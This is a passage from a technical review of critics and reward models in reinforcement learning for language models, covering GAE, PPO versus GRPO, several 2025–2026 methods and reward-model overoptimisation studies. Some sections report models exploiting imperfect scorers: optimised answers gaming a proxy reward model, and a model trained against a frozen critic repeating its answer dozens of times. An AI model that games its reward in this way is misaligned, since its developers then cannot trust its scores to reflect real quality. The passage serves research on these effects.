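Suppose a correct answer has three steps, and the critic's estimates before them are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The final reward is 1, so the errors are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. The advantages depend on λ:

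| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0, the second step gets a negative advantage because the critic's estimate fell after it. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, and each advantage is the reward minus the estimate before that step. A lower λ reduces the noise from later steps in the answer but relies more on the critic.

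### The average of several answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

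GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a solution has nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth, GRPO discourages all ten equally. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. But developers avoid a critic's errors and save the memory and computation it needs. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO.

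### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

PPO had worked well for short answers but failed on long chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and the scores fell. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on length, so the researchers looked for the cause in PPO's advantage estimates.

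Yuan and colleagues found that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage was biased upwards. Developers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score only complete answers. The critic therefore tends to give unfinished text a low score, which rises as the text nears completion. If this effect alone raises the estimate by 0.01 per token and λ = 0.95, the advantage of a token far from the end is 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 too high, while the excess near the end is only about 0.01. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this pattern favoured early tokens and so pushed the model towards short answers.

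The usual λ of 0.95 also kept the critic from correcting its errors. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that 0.95^100 is about 0.006. The real reward therefore has a weight of about 0.6% in the critic's training target 100 tokens before the end, and the critic's own later estimates make up the rest. A critic that starts out wrong thus learns mostly from its own errors. This would do no harm if the critic were accurate, because its estimates would stand in for the reward.

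### The repairs and their gains

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), makes two changes. Before the main training, it freezes the language model and trains the critic on the final rewards of the model's answers. During the main training, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the actor's advantages. The table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

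| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Most of the training problems were mathematical, and GRPO scored slightly higher on a test of science questions, 49.4% to 48.8%. The critic's advance training also has to stop at the right time. Early in the main training, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of advance critic training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The score may have fallen at 150 steps because the critic had begun to overfit.

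*VAPO* keeps both changes and adapts the actor's λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The method also includes four changes that do not concern the critic, such as extra training on the model's own correct answers. On the AIME problems of 2024, the full method scored 60, ordinary PPO scored 5, and DAPO, a strong method without a critic, scored 50. Taking out one part at a time gave these scores:

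| Part removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Training the critic in advance | 11 |
| Separate λ for critic and actor | 33 |
| λ adapted to length | 45 |
| Wider limit on raising a token's probability | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra training on correct answers | 54 |
| Several answers per prompt | 55 |

Removing the three changes to the critic and its advantages caused the largest drops in score. But the critic may explain less of the ten-point lead over DAPO than this suggests, because the extra training on correct answers accounts for about six points.

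### Flat estimates within an answer

A repaired critic can still miss the points that determine whether an answer is correct. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with λ = 1 throughout. They took 64 answers, stopped each at 19 points, and let the model continue from each point 128 to 256 times. The measured chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimate hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening.

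As training went on, the critic got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but its estimates varied less within each answer. A score such as explained variance can therefore improve while the critic becomes less useful for judging individual steps.

How much an inaccurate critic harms training depends on λ, the parameter in generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Suppose a critic outputs 0.5 throughout a correct answer. The only nonzero temporal-difference error is 0.5, at the last token. With λ = 1, PPO credits every token equally, much as GRPO does, with an advantage of 0.5. With λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets an advantage of only 0.003, so the model learns almost nothing from its early reasoning.

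Li and colleagues give two reasons for the flattening. One is that every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. For a single answer, the critic's loss splits into two parts:

average of (V − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the answer

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3 in the first half of an answer and 0.7 in the second, and the answer turns out correct. A critic that outputs these values has a loss of 0.29, while one that outputs 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25. Over enough answers, the true values still give the smallest loss, so the variance term alone does not make a flat critic best. But a long half-written answer almost never occurs twice, so the critic usually has only one outcome to learn from for each.

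The other reason is that neighbouring states differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically. Updating the estimate for one state therefore changes its neighbours' estimates by nearly the same amount.

The same pattern appeared on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. With the same training settings, the critic's value estimates across the grid became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. This may be partly because a larger grid needs more training.

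Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, and adds a fourth near the end of very long ones. At these three points, the error in the critic's changes within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose as well:

| Model size (parameters) | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
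| 8 billion | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

With three randomly placed points, the smaller model scored 36.6%, no better than with ordinary PPO. The variance term also covers only three estimates here, so training on fewer points is not enough to beat PPO, and their spacing seems to matter.

### Ranking actions far from the outcome

An agent that uses tools or moves through a simulated house takes many steps, each made up of many tokens. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that critics' explained variance and ordering accuracy both fall with distance from the outcome. They compared the estimates of ordinary PPO critics with the outcomes of several runs of each possible action in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the third of decisions furthest from the outcome, the critics ranked actions almost at chance.

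Ordering accuracy generally improved during training, but unevenly, and the critic's loss fell and then rose. Measurement noise may explain some of the decline in accuracy with distance from the end of the task. If early actions differ less in value than late ones, a few runs of each are not enough to rank them reliably either.

Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability that the agent will finish the task. An action gets extra credit if this probability rises after it, with later changes counting less. SCALE weights this credit by how reliable the predictions are in the current batch. If half the runs succeed, always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.15 and an explained variance of 0.4 then gets a weight of (1 − 0.15/0.25) × 0.4 = 0.16. A critic that does no better than the constant prediction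 gets a weight of zero, which leaves only the ordinary advantage.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks. PPO reached 80.4% and 68.7%, and the best other method reached 94.5% and 79.7%. It is less clear that predicting success caused the improvement. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and computer applications, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.1% with SCALE, 39.9% with SCALE without the success output, and 26.7% with PPO. Without that output, SCALE should be little more than PPO with one advantage per step, so more than half of the gain over PPO seems to come from something other than predicting success, perhaps from giving credit to whole steps instead of tokens.

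Developers can assign credit to single steps without a critic. In *VICT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced each condition that the final checker tests back to the action that met or broke it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 81.7% of WebShop tasks, compared with 56.8% under GRPO. SCALE reached 78.1% with a model of the same size. But VICT's method works only if the checker is a program whose separate tests developers can inspect.

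### Critics that reason before giving a value

An ordinary critic reads a half-written solution once and outputs a number. Judging a solution can take much more work, such as finding an error in an earlier line and working out whether the model is likely to notice it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical results that some value functions need long chains of dependent calculations, which a fixed-depth network probably cannot perform in one pass, however wide it is.

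In one experiment, critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to estimate the value function of one fixed language model, with ten random seeds per size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the error varied sharply between seeds.

Their generative critic first writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the model that is solving the problem and that model's recent success rate. The critic's own training reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome. Its error was lower than an ordinary critic's at every size and kept falling as size increased. It was also better at picking the best of several possible next segments of a solution:

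| Segments to choose from | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

General ability was not enough for accurate value estimates. GPT-5, prompted for these estimates without further training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's larger error to its lack of information about the particular model whose success it had to predict.

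The model trained with the better critic improved less than the critic itself had. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO, although the lead was still growing late in training. Each training round took about 2.1 times as much computation as with PPO. The critic's scoring scale is also coarse, so two steps worth 0.50 and 0.52 would normally both get a 5.

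### Extra runs where the critic is probably wrong

Monte Carlo values avoid the critic's errors, but running a long task many times from every state takes a lot of compute. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) uses extra runs only where they should reduce the critic's error most. The tasks are so long that the agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and an agent can start again from each summary.

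After n runs from a state with an average result G, FOCUS uses the value

(V + nG) / (1 + n)

where V is the critic's estimate. If V is 0.8 and three runs all fail, the value drops to 0.2. The critic then trains on the results. To choose where to run next, the method estimates how much one more run would reduce the error at each state. Suppose the critic gives one state 0.9 and another 0.1, and a single run from each has failed. The formula rates a further run from the first state as more than 15 times as useful as one from the second.

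Jiang and colleagues compared FOCUS with GRPO and with VinePPO, which replaces the critic with extra runs from intermediate states. All three generated the same amount of text per training step, with a 9-billion-parameter model unless noted:

| Test | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching documents) | 48.2% | 46.6% | 55.4% | 2.4 to 12.1 |
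| DeonticBench (applying legal rules) | 52.4% | 49.4% | 56.5% | 0.6 to 7.7 |
| LocBench (finding the file to fix) | 70.1% | 67.8% | 72.4% | −1.2 to 8.1 |
| DeonticBench, 27-billion-parameter model | 74.3% | 74.9% | 76.3% | −1.2 to 5.3 |

The last two intervals include zero, so those gains could be due to chance. On DeonticBench, placing the extra runs at random gave 52.7%, about the same as GRPO. Placing them where success and failure both seemed likely gave 55.9%, close to FOCUS. Where the runs go therefore matters, but other sensible rules may do nearly as well. The main comparison omits ordinary PPO, so it cannot show how much FOCUS improves on a critic without extra runs.

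Agents trained with GRPO also made far fewer tool calls late in training. They increasingly submitted an answer right after a summary, even when they still had documents to read. Jiang and colleagues suspect that giving one score to a whole run easily reinforces such shortcuts.

### When a critic is worth its cost

These studies mostly compare methods at a single batch size, meaning the number of answers or runs per update, and the choice of batch size can decide the winner. Wei and colleagues therefore compared PPO and GRPO at many batch sizes, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They ask how closely an update points in the direction that would raise the expected reward fastest. For a batch of B runs, the expected cosine of the angle between the two directions is about

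c / √(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means the directions match. The number c is the cosine for the average update, so errors in the critic can lower it. The noise ν measures how much single runs scatter around that average. Larger batches reduce the effect of ν but cannot raise the cosine above c.

Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO, which uses no critic, has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 100 runs per update, the cosine is 0.33 with the critic and 0.22 with GRPO. With 10,000 runs, it is 0.78 with the critic and 0.91 with GRPO. GRPO has the higher cosine above about 2,200 runs.

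Longer tasks should move that point to larger batches. If one reward between 0 and 1 has to account for H actions, the limit on the variance of GRPO-style updates grows in proportion to H. Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and the running robot HalfCheetah. Between 5 and 200 steps, ν rose from 13 to 533 on Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO did better than a version of PPO that relies only lightly on its critic:

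| Steps per run | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 1,024 | PPO ahead at 16,384, the largest tested |
| 200 | Tie at 65,536, the largest tested | PPO ahead at 65,536, the largest tested |

Language models followed a similar pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. In the longest tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran commands on a computer for up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points on these tasks with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other with batches of 2,048.

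The case for a critic is therefore strongest when runs are long and require a lot of computation. On the computer tasks, PPO with 128 runs per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU hours instead of 342. But with 2,048 runs per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

The comparison favours the critics because they received information that the language model did not have: the correct answer and a worked solution for mathematics, and the grading tests and target state for the computer tasks. Other features limit how far the results carry over. The computer tasks had one training run per setting, and the researchers measured update directions only on the control tasks. The language models in the studies described here have at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

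It is also unclear whether the actor should use the critic as more than a baseline to compare rewards with. On the control tasks, setting λ = 1 changed PPO's scores by less than 0.004 compared with relying lightly on the critic. But in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, raising the actor's λ from 0.99 to 1 lowered the AIME score from 41.9% to 29.4%. Answers in those experiments ran to thousands of tokens, so the extra noise at λ = 1 may have mattered more.

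### Which classical faults appear here

Divergence is less of a threat to language-model critics than to critics for robots or Atari agents. A critic trained with λ = 1 doesn't bootstrap, and it learns from answers that the current model has just written, so training avoids two parts of the deadly triad, bootstrapping and off-policy data. This protection weakens when developers save time by training on slightly old answers. Wei and colleagues did this on the computer tasks, where a run could come from a model up to four updates old. A critic can also ruin training without diverging, as in PPO's collapse in 2025, which was caused by a steady bias in the critic's estimates.

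Overestimation is also less likely to grow, because the critic's target contains no maximum over possible tokens. If the model starts to favour text that the critic overrates, the next round's rewards reveal the error, so it can be corrected. This would not happen if developers froze the critic and used it as the only reward.

Hidden confounding should not arise, because the model's choices depend only on the text so far, which the critic also receives. Giving the critic extra information, such as the correct answer, does not bias the average update as long as that information is independent of the choice of the next token, given the text so far. Such a critic has everything the model has, unlike the robot critics that were given the simulator's state but not the actor's memory.

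Fresh data help much less with weak discrimination, because each new answer still provides only one outcome for thousands of states. If the chance of success rises from 0.3 to 1 over 7,000 tokens, the average change per token is 0.0001, far too small to measure with any practical number of runs. SCALE, the generative critic and FOCUS all assign credit to whole steps or segments, so the critic has fewer and larger differences to detect.

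## Do reward models fail in the same ways?

During training, a language model's critic can recover from overestimation because new results keep correcting it. A reward model usually gets no such correction, because developers train it on a fixed set of labels and then freeze it. They then look for high-scoring answers, either by training a language model on the scores or by choosing among many answers. Reward models therefore rarely diverge, but they share the critics' other two faults.

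### Fixed labels and moving ones

A reward model is trained to predict a label, such as which of two answers a person preferred. Updating the model doesn't change the label, so reward model training lacks the feedback that can cause value estimates to diverge.

Step-level (process) reward models are closer to critics, because their labels are often estimates. To label steps, *Dyve* (2025) has a language model complete partial solutions and uses binary search to find the first wrong step. For a 16-step solution, the search takes about four checks. These labels come from finished solutions, so they still involve no bootstrapping. But like any value, they hold only for the language model that wrote the continuations.

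Training a reward model reintroduces bootstrapping if the label for each step is the model's own score for the next step. This amounts to temporal-difference learning with γ = 1. The scores can't grow without limit if the network's output is bounded between 0 and 1, but they can still be consistent with one another and all be wrong, as in the corridor.

Retraining during a search creates a weaker feedback loop. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes several methods that do this, including ReST-MCTS*, which alternates between searching with a step-level model and retraining both that model and the language model. The scores influence which partial solutions receive labels. If a sound approach gets a low score, the search drops it, so it gets no label that could correct the score.

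### The gold-model experiment

Overestimation carries over to reward models more directly, because choosing the answer with the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect with GPT-3-era models. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from most of these labels.

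The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, separately using PPO and best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers are from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 0.44 for two answers and 2.43 for a thousand. The fitted formulas are

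best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, R for best-of-n peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and returns to zero at about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. PPO moved much further from the original model for the same gain, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods.

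Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising distance from the original model worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. If developers collect new labels and retrain the proxy in k rounds, the formula implies a gain of βd ln k, so four rounds would add about 1.4 when β = 0.25 and d = 4. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Their setup also leaves out errors in the human judgements.

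### When more samples make the answer worse

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already too long. Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. If each proxy score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality, half of any gain in the score would be real on average, so choosing higher scores would always help.

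A few overrated answers are enough to cause a fall. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 1. Of the wrong answers, 1% score 2 and the rest score 0.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 512 | 8% |

A set of eight answers almost always includes at least one that is correct and rarely includes one that is overrated, but a set of 512 almost always includes an overrated answer.

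Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher average but wrong ones have the larger spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

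n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the averages differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, n* is about 7 for σ_w = 1.5 and about 3,000 for σ_w = 1.25. A small difference in spread therefore determines whether the decline matters in practice.

Recent reward models often have this pattern. Yano and colleagues tested six models near the top of a reward-model benchmark on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy fell with more samples in some settings and rose steadily in others.

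Their remedy fits two normal distributions to the scores as answers arrive, treats the higher-scoring group as correct, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated n*. With the reward model whose accuracy declined most often, it improved results on the problems where accuracy declined, with fewer samples. But it assumes that correct answers score higher on average, and nobody can check this for a new problem without knowing the answer.

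Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unusual answers instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and they use its error on a new answer as the penalty. It learned only from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n and the accuracy with 512 answers:

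| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the last two tests, choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse. The reward model dates from 2023, though it did better on GSM8K than two newer models of similar size. Like pessimism in offline learning, the penalty can reject an unusual answer that is correct.

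### Step-level scores in tree search

Best-of-n uses the scores once, at the end. A tree search uses them at every step to choose which partial solutions to continue, so it has more chances to select an error. Joo and Klabjan prove that the risk of error at each step compounds when the search keeps only the best-scoring partial solution. If each step has a 5% chance of losing every path to the right answer, a 20-step search fails 64% of the time. Generating more candidates per step makes it more likely that at least one is sound, but also more likely that a bad one gets an undeserved high score.

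Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared such searches with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8% |

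The first three results did not differ significantly, but the tree searches generated much more text. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The study tested only one language model with one reward model.

Search guided by a reward model can also lose its advantage as the search grows. In Yu, Li and Wang (2025), *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, beam search with a step-level model led independent sampling on GSM8K by more than 20 points when each produced one solution, but trailed it by about 5 when each produced 32. On the hardest level of MATH, a 2.5-point lead became a 38-point deficit. This comparison favours independent sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any solution is correct, while a user would still have to identify the correct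 one. However, in 77% to 89% of the failures of a version guided by a value model, the search at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy keeps partial solutions that differ from one another, because similar ones probably share the same scoring error. For a selected set, it maximises

sum of scores − B√(sum of similarities over all pairs)

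where B sets the strength of the penalty and each solution also pairs with itself. For two identical solutions, the square root is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is 1.41. With B = 0.5, the unrelated pair therefore wins unless its total score is more than 0.29 lower.

With 64 solutions on MATH-500, this raised step-level search accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2% for one language model and from 76.6% to 78.8% for another. Best-of-64 reached 65.8% and 76.8%. The paper's headline figure, a 17% to 35% improvement over ordinary step-level search, is an average relative gain. Much of it comes from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% gain.

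More search can also help on average when the scorer is imperfect. In *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), larger search budgets improved the true return in every comparison when the values were exact. At a budget of 15, the average gain was 0.119 with true rewards guiding the search and 0.025 with a learned critic. The critic's gains were not steady on every test.

### Features in the text and variables outside it

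A spurious feature is a property of the text that correlates with good ratings without causing them. Suppose raters approve only of informative answers, which are half of all answers. If 80% of informative answers and 20% of the others are long, a reward model that detects only length learns to predict 80% approval for long answers. If a language model then makes every answer long without adding information, the reward model still predicts 80% approval, but actual approval is 50%.

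Such a feature is visible in the text, so developers can look for it. They can change only an answer's length and ask for new ratings, or compare answers of equal length. In 2024, Tianqi Liu and colleagues used a causal diagram to design another remedy, which adds training pairs in which the losing answer was written for a different prompt. The losing answer may be long and well formatted, so the model learns to rely less on length and format.

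Correcting for length alone may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods. A length correction did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

A hidden confounder is missing from the recorded text. Suppose a company trains a reward model on ratings from live chats, and the log doesn't record which users are experts. Experts mostly get technical answers and rate harshly, while beginners mostly get plain answers and rate generously. With the hospital's numbers, technical answers would raise approval by 20 points in both groups, but approval in the log would be 46% for technical answers and 74% for plain ones. Changing the length or format of the answers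 would not reveal the error.

Preference data from paid raters mostly avoid this confounding. If a developer generates two answers to a recorded prompt and assigns a rater at random, the rater's tastes cannot have influenced the text. Confounding can return if raters edit the answers they judge, since a rater who likes lists may both add them and prefer answers that contain them.

Even with random assignment, a single score doesn't capture how individual raters differ. If 60% want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, a score that favours short answers is wrong for the 40%. Unlike many hospitals, however, a developer can easily randomise which users get technical answers.

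### A frozen critic as the only reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a critic and used it as the only reward. This setup should make a language model likely to exploit the critic's errors. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic with PPO on mathematics problems, using 563,200 answers that a program had checked. They then trained the language model for another 300 steps without further labels. Their method, RFPO (reward-free policy optimisation), scores each answer by the critic's estimate at its last token.

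This estimate was biased against longer answers, which scored lower than shorter answers to the same problem with the same outcome (correlation −0.43). Long answers are also more often wrong, so the researchers measured the effect of length separately for correct and wrong answers before subtracting it, which kept that real difference in the score. They then replaced the corrected score with 1 if it was above 0.52 and 0 otherwise. They fitted both adjustments to 512 checked answers, and the result agreed with the checker on 93% of them.

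Training failed without either adjustment:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw estimate | Answers 73% shorter and accuracy down 17 points after 100 steps |
| Cutoff only | Answers 20% shorter and accuracy down 4 points after 100 steps |
| Length correction only | Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 21% to 29%, then fell to 16% |
| Both | Answer length and accuracy roughly stable over 300 steps |

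The cutoff helps because a higher estimate doesn't increase the reward for an answer that already receives 1. In the third row, the model restated its answer about twice per response at the start and 68 times near the end.

At a limit of 5,120 tokens per answer, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for PPO with true labels. But the model started at 40.0%, so 300 steps with true labels added less than two points, and coming close to PPO's score was not a demanding test. The critic also began to approve too many answers. At first, it approved at most one percentage point more answers than were correct, but by step 300 the gap was about five points. It still ranked answers as well as before, so refitting its approval cutoff might have closed the gap. Without refitting, longer training could have widened it.

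RFPO also depended on the answers being similar to those the critic was trained on. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers finished, and 21% of the answers above the cutoff were correct. Training at that limit lowered accuracy from 49% to 39%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and refitted adjustments, about half the answers were unfinished, yet RFPO averaged 47.6% and PPO 46.6%. Li and colleagues also made only one small update per batch. In their earlier runs, 23 of the 29 with several updates per batch became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 with one, but these runs also differed in other ways.

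RFPO reduced the computation for 300 steps from 388 to 281 GPU hours, but preparing the critic had taken about 940 GPU hours. It therefore saves labels and computation only after developers have used a lot of both to prepare the critic.

### What a checker removes

A program can sometimes replace the reward model, for example by comparing a result with the known answer or running tests on code. The reward then doesn't depend on raters' tastes, and there is no learned score to exploit. Best-of-n selection also improves with every sample. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, 50 answers include a correct one 99.5% of the time, and a perfect checker will find it. According to Yano and colleagues, the chance of picking a correct answer approaches 100% much more slowly with an imperfect reward model, even when more samples always help.

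Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no such checker, and mathematics problems need a reference answer. A checker can also be too lenient. Suppose one answer in a thousand is correct, and one wrong answer in a hundred passes the tests. Then only 9% of the passing answers are correct, and generating more answers doesn't change that share. Training on the test results would reinforce the wrong answers along with the right ones.

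Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't show which steps helped.
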